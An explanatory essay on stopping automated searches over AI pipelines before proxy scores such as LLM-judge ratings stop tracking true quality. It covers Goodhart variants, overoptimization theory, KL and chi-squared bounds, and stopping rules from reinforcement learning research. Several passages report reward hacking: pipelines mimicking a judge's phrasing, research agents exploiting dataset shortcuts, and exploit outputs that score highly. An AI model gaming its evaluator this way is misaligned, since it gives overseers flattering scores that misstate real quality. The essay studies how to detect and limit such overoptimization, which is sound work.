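# Stopping the search for better AI pipelines before its scores stop tracking true quality

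## Why a search for better AI pipelines might need to stop early

An AI pipeline is a system that combines models, prompts, tools and ordinary code to do one job, such as answering bank customers' questions or sorting security alerts. According to *FAPO* (2026), a paper on automated prompt optimization, pipelines with several steps are now common in security, business analytics and office work. Engineers can improve a pipeline by changing its prompts and tools by hand. Many now use an outer optimization instead, which is a search that repeatedly changes the pipeline, scores the changed version and keeps the versions that score best.

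The search tries to raise a proxy score, which stands in for true quality. True quality is whatever the people running the search actually want, and they usually can't measure it often, if at all. The two tend to rise together at first, but with enough optimization the proxy score can keep rising while true quality levels off or drops. If that happens, some earlier version of the pipeline was the best one, and the people running the search have to find it without being able to see its true quality.

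### The outer loop

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, describe a loop of this kind in full. GEPA rewrites the prompts in a pipeline and leaves the weights of the models alone. The user supplies a starting pipeline, a set of example tasks, a metric and a budget of runs. The program splits the tasks into a feedback set and a validation set, and then works like this:

1. It picks a candidate, that is, one version of the pipeline, from a pool that at first holds only the starting version. The choice is random among candidates that do best on at least one validation task, so the search does not get stuck on a single leader.
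2. It runs the candidate on a small batch of feedback tasks and collects the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message.
3. A language model reads all this and proposes a new prompt for one component.
4. The program runs the changed pipeline on the same batch. If the average score went up, the new version joins the pool and gets a score on the whole validation set.
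5. When the budget runs out, the program returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The only stopping condition, in step 5, is about money. Other searches also stop only when their budget runs out. *DrugSAGE* (2026), a paper on AI agents for drug discovery, reproduces the instructions for an automatic optimizer called Autoresearch: keep a change if the validation metric improved, revert it otherwise, and "NEVER STOP" until the budget of 20 experiments is used up.

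These searches can be quick and often work, so the case for stopping them early can't be that they are useless. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a search over the code around a model (the "harness") that finishes in a few hours. In *The Optimizer Is the Agent*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) let a single agent run the whole search, deciding what to evaluate, what to edit and when to restart, and report gains of 2 to 40 percent over strong baselines across 14 tasks.

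Suppose a company wants a more helpful support assistant. Experts would take far too long to grade every candidate, so the company has a large language model (LLM) grade the answers. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), an LLM judge graded summaries of support cases about 15 times faster than human annotators and agreed with an expert auditor more closely than they did on almost every measure. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a helpfulness score that combines a small trained evaluator with seven yes-or-no prompts to GPT-4 and agrees with expert labels about 80 percent of the time.

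*Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) describes a more careful process than most companies would probably follow. Three operations analysts labelled real conversations and explained each label, GEPA refined the judges' instructions, and the team then tested 11 variants of the agent on live customers. A company in more of a hurry would skip the live tests and have the outer loop optimize the judge's ratings directly, rewriting the assistant's prompts a few hundred times and keeping whatever the judge rated highest.

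An automated judge's reliability depends on what it rates. For one agent that routes customers in distress, *Helping Customers in Distress* (2026) reports agreement between automated and human ratings of 76 to 92 percent on objective criteria, but only around 60 percent on qualities like empathy and frustration. These rates may not hold for the answers a search produces, because the search selects answers that the judge scored highly.

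### Goodhart's law

In 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about British monetary policy that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes." The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) argues that the phrase covers several mechanisms and distinguishes four.

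In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so picking the highest scorers also favors those whose scores were raised by noise. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Height correlates with ability, but the tallest player available is rarely the best.

The extremal variant occurs when selection reaches a range where the old relationship between the score and true quality no longer holds. For example, a wind gauge may read too low above the speeds it was designed for, so its readings track storm damage well in ordinary weather but badly in a hurricane.

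Causal Goodhart occurs when an intervention changes a metric without changing the quality it is meant to measure. For example, grades correlate with learning, but a teacher who changes the grades in the gradebook doesn't help students learn more.

The adversarial variant requires a second party with its own goals. In a possibly legendary story from colonial India, British authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the money.

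All four can apply to a judge or to a reward model, which is a model trained to predict which outputs people prefer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses answer length to show how two of them differ. The problem is extremal if longer answers really were better throughout the reward model's training data, but stop being better past some length the data never reached. It is causal if informative answers merely happened to be long, so that padding an answer never made it better.

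The variants of Goodhart's law matter for stopping because only some of them make true quality fall as the search continues. Gao and colleagues show that regressional Goodhart with well-behaved noise only shrinks the gains. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, half of each extra point of proxy score is real, and more search still helps on average. They attribute the decline in their own measured curves mainly to extremal Goodhart. *Embedded Agency* points out that this variant involves a sharp change in behaviour and is harder to predict.

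The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the taxonomy's "adversarial" category is too broad to be of much use and that "regressional" doesn't feel like what the original law was about. The second objection seems fair, since any imperfect measurement has some regressional error. That is a reason to treat regressional error separately from the other categories in deciding when to stop a search.

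### Luck, and measuring the wrong thing

A cruder division is more useful in practice. A score can mislead because of sampling error, which is due to chance, or because of misspecification, which would remain however much data was used.

Sampling error alone can make a search appear to find a better pipeline. Suppose a company tests twenty candidate pipelines on 200 conversations each, and all of them have a true resolution rate of 80 percent. Each measured rate then has a standard error of about 2.8 points. If the errors are independent, the highest measured rate will be about 85 percent on average, a five-point gain with no real improvement. With 2,000 conversations per candidate, the apparent gain drops below two points, and with enough data it disappears.

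More data does not fix a misspecified score. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) lists a preference for longer and more agreeable answers among the documented biases of LLM judges. Scoring ten times as many conversations would give a more precise estimate of that bias but would not remove it. One odd consequence of misspecification appears in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), which reports prompt optimization in production that ended up mimicking the judge's phrasing.

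*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank outputs. A judge that gives every answer ten points too many does no harm, because the ranking is unchanged. But if it scores a padded answer above a correct one, it is misspecified, and a search will find pipelines that pad their answers. Wang and colleagues add that when AI judges replace human annotators, the reward takes on the judge's own blind spots.

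*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) makes much the same distinction between an evaluator's variance (how many repeated runs, how wide the confidence interval) and its integrity (the protections that keep the score close to true quality). It also describes an "overfitting tax", meaning that the more attempts a search ranks, the more likely the winner is one that the evaluator overrates. Both kinds of error contribute to this tax, but more test data reduces only the part that comes from chance.

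### Early stopping, and where it breaks

An old machine learning technique addresses part of this problem. Someone training a neural network sets aside some of the data, trains on the rest, and periodically checks the error on the held-out part. Training keeps lowering the error on the training data, but the held-out error falls only until the network begins to memorize quirks of its training examples, and then it rises. The trainer stops when several checks in a row show no improvement and keeps the version with the lowest held-out error.

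This works because the held-out examples are new but have the true labels, so they are a sample of the real target. Gao and colleagues point out that overfitting is a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy and performance on everything else as the goal. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of a textbook on learning from human feedback, distinguishes overfitting, where a model keeps improving on data that is too narrow, from overoptimization, which comes from optimizing too hard for an outside signal that doesn't match the real aim.

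Outer searches already use held-out data. *HarnessFlow* (2026) selects the version with the best validation score, then reports its score on separate test tasks. *MemoHarness* (2026) also selects by validation score, so its final version sometimes scores below the peak seen during the search. *SoL-Pi* (2026) also keeps its final evaluation separate from development, and cites earlier work on how overlapping tasks can overstate gains. These are sensible protections against luck, as are the stopping rules researchers have built for hyperparameter search (the automated choice of training settings).

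A stopping rule based on held-out scores doesn't help when the metric itself is off. If the support company's judge overrates long answers, it will also overrate them in a thousand fresh conversations. The held-out scores will keep rising, and the rule will never stop the search.

Akhbari describes a project called the Automated Alignment Researcher, in which agents looking for better training methods found shortcuts in the datasets, such as favouring the most frequent answer in mathematics problems. The shortcuts scored just as well on the held-out split because it had the same regularities.

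A second evaluator can catch some of what the first one misses. Lambert describes an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split a set of human preference data in half and trained a separate reward model on each part. They optimized against one model and tracked the scores from the other. At around 150,000 training samples, gains on the first stopped carrying over to the second. This kind of divergence can only reveal errors that the two models don't share. If the human raters behind both halves had liked flattery, both models would have learned to reward it, and the two scores would have gone up together.

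### The turning point and the cost of missing it

The turning point is the amount of optimization at which true quality is highest. Going past it is overoptimization. Here is an invented search of six rounds, with both quantities on a scale of 100:

| Round | Proxy score | True quality | Lost by stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 14 |
| 2 | 70 | 68 | 6 |
| 3 | 78 | 73 | 1 |
| 4 | 84 | 74 | 0 |
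| 5 | 89 | 71 | 3 |
| 6 | 93 | 65 | 9 |

True quality peaks at round 4. A team that stops at round 2 ends up 6 points below that peak, compared with 9 points for a team that runs to the end. A rule that always halts at the first sign of trouble could therefore lose nearly as much quality as having no rule. Even round 6 beats the starting version by 5 points.

The gap between the columns is by itself a poor guide to when to stop. It opens in round 2 and widens every round after that, including the two in which true quality is still rising. A team that could see the gap would know that the proxy overstated the pipeline's quality, but not whether the next round would raise or lower true quality. The proxy column is little help either, because it looks much the same on either side of round 4. Its gains do shrink (10, 8, 6, 5, 4), but they would also shrink in a healthy search that was running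 out of improvements.

Stopping early has a safety motive as well as a commercial one. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services rather than as a single agent with goals. Sotala (2020), on the Alignment Forum, defines a service as something that delivers bounded results for some task with bounded resources in bounded time. In slides from January 2019, Drexler located general intelligence in the automated development of new services, and in a passage quoted by Pablo (2022) he treats agents as one class of product among others. The hope is that bounded parts are easier to keep safe. One reply is that bounds on the parts don't bound the whole. If the services are joined into a pipeline that is tuned on outcomes, the search will favour any change in any component that raises the final score, and the result may act as one strong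 optimizer of the proxy even though no component has that aim. A defender of the services picture can answer that the outer search is itself a service with a budget. That's true, but we can't infer from a limit on compute how far the proxy may drift from what people want, and with a bad enough judge even twenty experiments could be too many.

### Measuring how far a search has gone

Rounds are a clumsy unit of optimization pressure, since one search may change a comma per round and another may rewrite everything. Researchers often use KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far a system's outputs have moved from those of its starting version. For each output of the new system, take the logarithm of how many times likelier the new system is to produce it than the old one was, and average over the new system's outputs:

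KL = average of log( p_new(y) / p_old(y) ), with y drawn from the new system

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and zero means that nothing has changed.

The simplest search to measure this way is best-of-n: draw n candidates and keep the one with the highest proxy score. Rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw lands anywhere on that scale with equal chance. The best of n draws lands at u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is also how many times likelier best-of-n makes that output. Averaging the logarithm gives log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u, and that last average works out at −1/n. So

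KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Distance grows slowly with the number of candidates drawn, from about 1.4 nats for 10 candidates to about 6 for 1,000 and about 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried.

For years papers used this formula as an exact value. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is only an upper bound. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n gets, best-of-n can at most return the good output every time, which is a KL of log 2, or about 0.7 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when the same output is unlikely to come up twice among the n draws. That should hold for long written answers, but it won't for a pipeline component that only chooses between "refund" and "escalate".

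A more serious limitation of KL is that the same number of nats may not be the right stopping point for every search. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n, both to improve true quality and to damage it, and they advise against using KL to compare different methods. A small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a system's behaviour while adding little KL, and a large change can leave the important behaviour unaffected. Counting candidates may be more practical for a search over whole pipelines. Akhbari advises counting every attempt the search has evaluated, because spreading the same budget over more generations does not necessarily make the winner more trustworthy.

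## A stopping rule for reinforcement learning that comes with a proof

Knowing how far a search has moved is more useful when we also know a limit on how wrong the proxy can be. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) combine the two into a stopping rule for one restricted setting and prove that the rule prevents overoptimization there. The setting is reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The proxy reward corresponds to the proxy score, and the true reward to true quality.

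Applying the rule doesn't require measuring the true reward, but it does require a limit on how far the two rewards differ. The rule is also very cautious, and in the paper's own experiments it gave up more true reward on average than it saved.

### Behaviour as a point, reward as a direction

The proof concerns a Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent in an environment. The process has finitely many states and actions. In each state the agent picks an action, collects a reward that depends on the state and the action, and moves to a new state with fixed probabilities. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability that the agent picks each action in each state.

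The total reward is a complicated function of these probabilities, which makes policies awkward to compare. Karwowski and colleagues therefore describe each policy by its occupancy measure, a list with one number for every pair of a state and an action. The number is how often the policy takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted:

η(s, a) = Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s and takes action a at time t)

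The expected total reward, called the return, is then a weighted sum. Multiply each entry of the list by the reward for that pair, and add up:

J = Σ η(s, a) · R(s, a)

So the return is linear in the occupancy measure, and the rest of the argument depends on this.

The occupancy measures of all possible policies form a convex polytope, which is a solid with flat faces, like a cube or a pyramid but usually in many more dimensions. Each policy is a point in this solid, and the corners are deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward is the direction in which moving the point raises the return fastest. Changing the policy can't move the point out of the space that the polytope lies in, since the total discounted time, for example, is fixed. Karwowski and colleagues therefore first project the reward onto that space and drop the rest.

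The angle θ between the projected proxy reward and the projected true reward measures how much the two disagree. At 0 degrees, they rank all policies identically. At 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction doesn't change the true reward, and at larger angles it lowers the true reward from the first step.

### Why the true reward turns down

Suppose a support assistant makes one decision per conversation: it gives a brief answer, a padded answer or no answer. The occupancy measure is then just the probabilities of these three choices, and the possible policies form a triangle. The true reward is 1 for a brief answer, 0.7 for a padded answer and 0 for no answer. The judge scores them 0.9, 1 and 0. The angle between these two rewards is about 22 degrees.

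If the assistant starts with equal probabilities, the fastest way to raise the judge's score is to give fewer non-answers and more of both kinds of answer, with padded answers increasing slightly faster than brief ones. True quality rises too, because either kind of answer is better than a non-answer. When the non-answers run out, the point reaches an edge of the triangle and can't keep moving in its original direction. The search then continues along the edge, where the only way to raise the score is to replace brief answers with padded ones.

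| | Brief | Padded | None | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| On reaching the edge | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| End | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The judge overrates padded answers by the same 0.3 throughout the search. True quality falls because the search has used up the changes that improved both true quality and the judge's score.

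This is how Karwowski and colleagues explain Goodhart's law in reinforcement learning in general. They assume that training roughly follows steepest ascent, which always moves the point in the available direction that raises the proxy fastest. The path bends each time it meets a new face of the polytope. The true reward often keeps rising after a bend, and it can fall only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the angle between the proxy and the perpendicular to the face. In the triangle, these angles are about 22 and 5 degrees.

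They also prove that the proxy's gain per unit of distance never increases along such a path. If a later stretch were steeper than the one before it, a straight line cutting the corner between them would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, that line was available, and steepest ascent would have taken it. The path therefore points less and less towards the proxy, so further optimization becomes more likely to lower the true reward.

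### The theorem and the rule

A step from policy A to policy B makes an angle φ with the proxy reward. A true reward is admissible if it lies within an angle θ of the proxy, so the worst admissible reward for this step is at an angle φ + θ to it. A step lowers a reward when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees, so this step can lower some admissible reward exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ.

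The proxy's gain per unit of distance is cos φ times the length of the projected proxy reward. Substituting this gives the paper's Theorem 1, which holds for any two policies. Some admissible true reward ranks A above B if and only if

(J₁(B) − J₁(A)) / ‖η_B − η_A‖ < sin θ · ‖MR₁‖

where J₁ is the proxy return, MR₁ is the projected proxy reward, and the double bars mean ordinary straight-line length. The paper states the theorem for angles up to 180 degrees, but it only makes sense up to 90. Past that point sin θ shrinks again while the set of admissible rewards keeps growing.

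Corollary 1 makes this a stopping rule. Optimization stops the first time the proxy's gain per unit of distance, checked before each step, is smaller than sin θ · ‖MR₁‖.

Suppose the projected proxy reward has length 1 and the path has three straight segments, on which the proxy rises by 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2 per unit of distance. The thresholds for θ = 10, 30 and 45 degrees are 0.17, 0.50 and 0.71. At 10 degrees the rule never stops the search. At 30 degrees it stops before the third segment, and at 45 degrees before the second. The last three columns of the table below give the change in true reward per unit of distance under the least favourable admissible reward, assuming that reward also has length 1.

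| Segment | Proxy gain | φ | Worst case, θ = 10° | θ = 30° | θ = 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0° | +0.98 | +0.87 | +0.71 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 53° | +0.45 | +0.12 | −0.14 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 78° | +0.03 | −0.32 | −0.55 |

The rule depends only on the least favourable admissible reward. With θ = 45 degrees, the most favourable one would rise by 0.99 per unit of distance along the second segment, but the rule stops because the least favourable one would fall by 0.14.

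In the triangle, with θ set to the real angle of 22 degrees, the rule would stop the search at the edge, exactly at the turning point. But it would also stop there if the judge were right that padded answers are better.

According to Corollary 1, the stopping point maximizes the return under the least favourable admissible reward, making it worst-case optimal "in a certain sense". This looks a little too strong in three or more dimensions, because a bend can lower one admissible reward while the reward that has gained least so far is still rising. The theorem does support the weaker guarantee that no admissible true reward has fallen on any step up to the stopping point. This holds even if the training method doesn't follow steepest ascent, although the rule may then stop at a worse point than necessary.

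An implementation of the rule should follow the corollary instead of the pseudocode, which has the inequality backwards. The pseudocode continues while the proxy's gain is at or below the threshold, so in the three-segment example it would stop before the first segment. The conference version, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, has the same error. The 2023 version also defines the size of a drop as the final true return minus the peak, which can never be positive, although the results report drops as positive numbers. The conference version corrects this sign in the main text but not in an appendix. Neither error affects the theorem.

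### What the experiments found

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small artificial environments, including grid worlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each one they drew two rewards at random, treated the first as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to get proxies at a range of distances from the true one. They then optimized each proxy under increasing pressure, using two training methods that start from random behaviour and become steadily greedier.

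This produced 30,400 data points, and in 19.3 percent of them the true reward peaked and then fell. More distant proxies tended to have larger drops and earlier peaks, as the geometry predicts, but the relationship was loose. In a follow-up on random environments, the angle accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in the size of the drop.

With the stopping rule, there were no drops. The experimenters had sampled both rewards, so they could give the rule the correct angle, and by the theorem no drop can happen when the angle is correct. The result is therefore mainly a check that the theory still holds when the implementation is approximate. It isn't evidence about how the rule would perform with a guessed angle.

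On average, stopping with this rule lost from 10 percent of the true reward in random environments to 44 percent in cliff environments. Weighting the paper's figures by the number of runs gives an overall loss of about 26 percent, excluding 320 runs in which numerical problems produced no figure. These averages include the runs where stopping early gained true reward, so in every type of environment, letting the search finish was better on average than stopping it with this rule.

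The main reason is that four-fifths of the runs had no drop to prevent, and the rule stopped many of them early anyway. In the random environments the median loss was only about 0.1 percent, so the average loss of 10 percent came from a minority of runs that lost a lot.

Even when there was a drop, stopping early often lost more reward than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to those runs, relating the size of the drop to the reward lost by stopping early. According to that line, the two are equal when the drop is about a fifth of the range between the worst and best possible returns. The fit is rough, explaining 23 percent of the variation, but small drops were the most common, so most drops were probably smaller than the reward lost by avoiding them. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method only where avoiding a drop is essential.

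The 19.3 percent figure depends on how the experimenters generated the rewards, so it shouldn't be read as the chance that a real project will overshoot. A commenter on the paper's Alignment Forum summary, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, called random selection of rewards "an extremely dubious assumption", because random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular. Mixing the two rewards partly addresses this objection because it produces near proxies as well as distant ones. But people who design a proxy make different errors from a random number generator, so overshooting could be more or less common with their proxies.

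### Where the angle comes from

The guarantee holds only if the real angle is no larger than θ, the assumed one. Karwowski and colleagues note that if it is larger, the result can in the worst case be as bad as not stopping at all. In the three-segment example, a team that assumed 10 degrees when the real angle was 30 would run the third segment and could lose 0.32 per unit of distance. Assuming too large an angle keeps the guarantee but gives up more reward. As θ approaches 90 degrees, the rule allows little beyond the first straight stretch.

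The proxy reward can't be used to estimate θ because, as the forum summary points out, it looks the same whether the true reward rises or falls after a bend. The paper suggests estimating θ from the method and amount of data used to learn the proxy, or directly from expensive expert judgements.

Such an estimate might have to be very precise. If two reward tables each have 10,000 entries of plus or minus 1 and differ in a single entry, the angle between them is only about 1.1 degrees before projection. If that entry is an exploit the agent can repeat indefinitely, most of the damage comes from a difference that nearly any practical estimate of the angle would miss.

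Another comment on the forum summary objects more broadly that Goodhart's law "is about generalization, not approximation." The commenter's examples include Soviet factories that were rewarded for the number of nails they produced, and so made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. Once the factories began to aim at the count, it was no longer even a rough measure of useful output. On this view, someone who can bound the measure's error everywhere has already assumed away the hard part of the problem.

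The objection that an angle bound assumes the problem away is serious, because the bound has to cover every state and action, including those no one has yet seen the agent reach. But the bound doesn't assume away the whole problem, since a fifth of the experimental runs had a drop even though every angle was known.

The occupancy measure is also hard to obtain. It can be estimated by running the policy many times and counting visits, which is slow and noisy, or computed from the environment's transition probabilities, which are unknown for most real systems. Even in the toy environments, Karwowski and colleagues found it infeasible to compute the exact path of steepest ascent, because the number of deterministic policies grows exponentially with the number of states. They used the two training methods to approximate the path instead.

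Karwowski and colleagues sketch a less wasteful procedure in an appendix to the paper. When training reaches the rule's stopping point, the team collects better information about the true reward, replaces the proxy with a more accurate one, lowers θ and continues. They prove that this ends at the best policy for the true reward if the information keeps improving without limit, but they report no experiments with it.

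### From policies to pipelines

Theorem 1 compares any two policies, however far apart, which suits pipeline search well. It doesn't require training in small steps, so it still applies when an outer loop makes a large change by rewriting a whole prompt.

Both versions must be policies in the same environment, with the same states, actions and transition probabilities. A new prompt can meet this condition because it changes what the assistant writes but not the customers or databases. A new tool gives the assistant new actions, so a team would have to define a larger environment in advance that contains every tool the search might add.

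The score must also be linear in occupancy. An average of judge ratings qualifies if each state records the whole conversation so far. A score based on the slowest 5 percent of responses doesn't qualify. Neither does a win rate against the current best version, because the reward changes during the search. The theorem also treats returns as exact, but a team's measured scores include sampling error.

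The worst problem is how the theorem measures distance. Suppose an assistant can give a million different replies, a tiny number for text. The old and new versions each choose evenly among 100 replies, with none in common. The judge's scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 across all million replies, and the new version scores 0.1 higher on average. The distance between the versions is about 0.14, so the proxy gains about 0.7 per unit of distance. But the projected proxy reward has length 0.2 × √1,000,000 = 200. The rule permits the change only if sin θ is at most 0.7/200, so θ can be at most 0.2 degrees.

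No one could certify a judge that precisely, so the rule would reject an ordinary improvement. It would do so because the length of the proxy reward counts all million replies equally, including the 999,800 that neither version gives. Another comment on the forum summary warns that reinforcement learning on language models is probably very unlike steepest ascent in this polytope, so even the explanation of why true reward falls may not apply to language models.

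### Counting errors where the system actually goes

The later paper *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) keeps the geometry but weights each error by how often it would come up. It replaces the angle with a correlation r between the proxy and true rewards, computed over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The base policy is some reasonable existing behaviour, such as human driving in a traffic simulator, where average speed is a fair proxy for short commutes. Outside those states and actions, the proxy can be arbitrarily wrong. This partly answers the objection about generalization, because evidence from ordinary use can establish a correlation over ordinary use.

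Laidlaw and colleagues subtract a penalty from the proxy reward instead of stopping the search early. The penalty grows as the new policy's occupancy measure moves away from the base policy's, and they prove a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. They use the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which averages the square of the likelihood ratio between new and old behaviour and subtracts 1, so the penalty rises sharply when any behaviour becomes far more common than it was. In their tests, this kind of penalty gave higher true reward than the usual penalty on action probabilities.

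Their target is also more modest than finding the turning point. They count reward hacking only when the true reward ends up below the base policy's, so a search whose true reward peaks and then loses half its gains doesn't count.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go back to the worst case. They consider every true reward with correlation r to the proxy and train against the least favourable one. Let g be the proxy's gain over the base policy, in standard deviations. Their theorem then says, with true reward also in standard deviations, that

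true gain ≥ r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

The first term rewards movement in the proxy's direction, and the second penalizes movement perpendicular to it. The expression has the same form as a penalty that Karwowski and colleagues derived as an alternative to stopping, with r in place of cos θ.

Applying the guarantee to best-of-n shows how useful it is in practice. The χ² divergence of best-of-n from a single draw is (n − 1)²/(2n − 1), by the same reasoning that gives its KL divergence. If the judge's scores are normally distributed, the bound is as follows.

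| Candidates drawn | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.7 | Guaranteed true gain, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.38 | 0.72 |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 1.77 | −0.22 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 2.07 | −0.92 | 0.42 |
| 64 | 2.34 | −1.98 | −0.10 |

Even with a correlation of 0.9, which would be excellent for an LLM judge, the guaranteed gain in true quality peaks at around 8 candidates and is gone by 64. Actual quality may keep rising. If true quality and the judge's score followed a joint normal distribution, the expected true gain would be 0.9 times the gain in the judge's score, or about 2.1 at 64 candidates and still rising. A team that knows only the correlation therefore can't tell whether to stop at 8 candidates or continue.

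Liu and colleagues tested their method in five environments, including traffic control, blood glucose management and a language model trained against a small reward model, with a much larger one as the true reward. The method achieved a better worst-case return than the earlier penalty. It requires a correlation, r, instead of an angle, but someone still has to choose the value, and they acknowledge that there is no principled way to do so. They tried several values in each environment and kept the one with the best worst-case return. The chosen r ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for glucose.

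The bound also requires that the new policy never does anything the base policy wouldn't. Best-of-n satisfies this automatically, since every output it returns is one the original system produced, but a pipeline with a rewritten prompt or a new tool may not. If the new version regularly gives answers that the old one would almost never have given, χ² becomes so large that the bound is useless. χ² is also difficult to estimate in those cases, because it depends on behaviour that hardly appears in the old version's records. Liu and colleagues train a separate network to estimate the likelihood ratios, and they report that in two environments it flagged no unfamiliar behaviour, possibly because it missed rare events.

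## Theory of when true quality peaks and when it does not

The rule of Karwowski and colleagues guards against a fall in true reward but does not establish that one would occur. True quality can rise for as long as the search runs, peak and then fall, or fall from the first step, depending on which candidates the proxy overrates and by how much.

### A proxy that is only noisy

Let a candidate's proxy score U be its true value V plus an error X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed around zero, with variances a and b. The expected true value of a candidate that scores u is then

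E[V | U = u] = u · a/(a + b)

When the two variances are equal, this gives Gao and colleagues' result that the expected true gain is half the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 4 implies an expected true gain of 2. The table applies this to best-of-n, with both variances equal to 1.

| Candidates drawn | Winner's expected proxy score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
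| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

As a team draws more candidates, the proxy overstates the winner's true quality by a growing amount, but that quality keeps rising. A team that stopped at 100 draws because of the gap would miss half a point of true quality that it could have gained by continuing to 1,000. The only reason to stop is that drawing candidates takes resources.

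Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, let the error have a covariance c with true value. If true value has variance a and the error has variance b, the fraction of the proxy score that is real becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) for very high scores. They assume that true value varies more than the error does, which keeps this fraction positive. Without that assumption it can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of proxy score lowers expected true value by a quarter of a point, so searching does harm from the second draw onward. Expected true value is a linear function of the proxy score in both cases, so jointly normal values and errors never produce a peak. The team should therefore search as long as its budget allows if the fraction is positive, and not search at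 all if it is negative.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also prove that the correlation between proxy and true value among the top scorers shrinks to zero, even while true value keeps rising. If the proxy's error is independent of true value and has the same variance, the correlation is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 among the top 1 percent. So a team that stopped searching because the proxy no longer seemed to rank its best candidates correctly would stop while true value was still rising.

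### One exploit in ten thousand

Now suppose one candidate in 10,000 is an exploit, with a true value of −5 and a higher proxy score than any non-exploit. The non-exploits' true values follow a standard normal distribution, and their proxy scores equal their true values exactly.

The winner of n draws is honest only if all n draws are honest, which has probability q = 0.9999ⁿ. The winner's expected true value is q·m − 5(1 − q), where m is the expected maximum of n standard normal values.

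| Candidates drawn | Chance that an exploit wins | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.53 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.43 |
| 400 | 3.9% | 2.66 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 2.46 |
| 10,000 | 63% | −1.74 |

True quality peaks near 390 draws. The peak moves to about 50 draws if exploits are ten times more common, and to about 3,100 if they are ten times rarer. The team doesn't know how common exploits are and can't easily find out by auditing ordinary outputs, since a random sample of 1,000 would contain no exploit 90 percent of the time. The overall correlation between score and true quality is also little help in detecting the problem, because it is about 0.99 if exploits score 10.

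Underestimating how common exploits are loses more true quality than overestimating it. Suppose the team assumes one exploit in 10,000 and stops at 390. If the real rate is one in 1,000, the team gets a true quality of about 0.4 instead of a possible 1.9. If the real rate is one in 100,000, it gets about 2.9 instead of 3.3.

Capping the judge's scores at 100 wouldn't help, because best-of-n uses only the order of the scores. If an exploit scores 100 and everything else scores lower, best-of-n picks the exploit, however small the margin.

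### How errors behave at the extremes

Many theoretical results depend on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. For example, a mediocre candidate with true value 0 needs an error of u to score u, while a good one with true value 1 needs an error of only u − 1. The table shows how many times more likely the smaller error is when errors follow a standard normal distribution, an exponential distribution with mean 1, or a power law whose density falls as x⁻³·⁵.

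| Score | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 8 | 1,800 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 16 | 5.4 million | 2.7 | 1.25 |

With normal errors, the evidence that a candidate is good keeps getting stronger as its score rises. With exponential errors, the evidence stops getting stronger. With power-law errors, it weakens toward zero, because an enormous error is nearly as likely as one that is a single point smaller.

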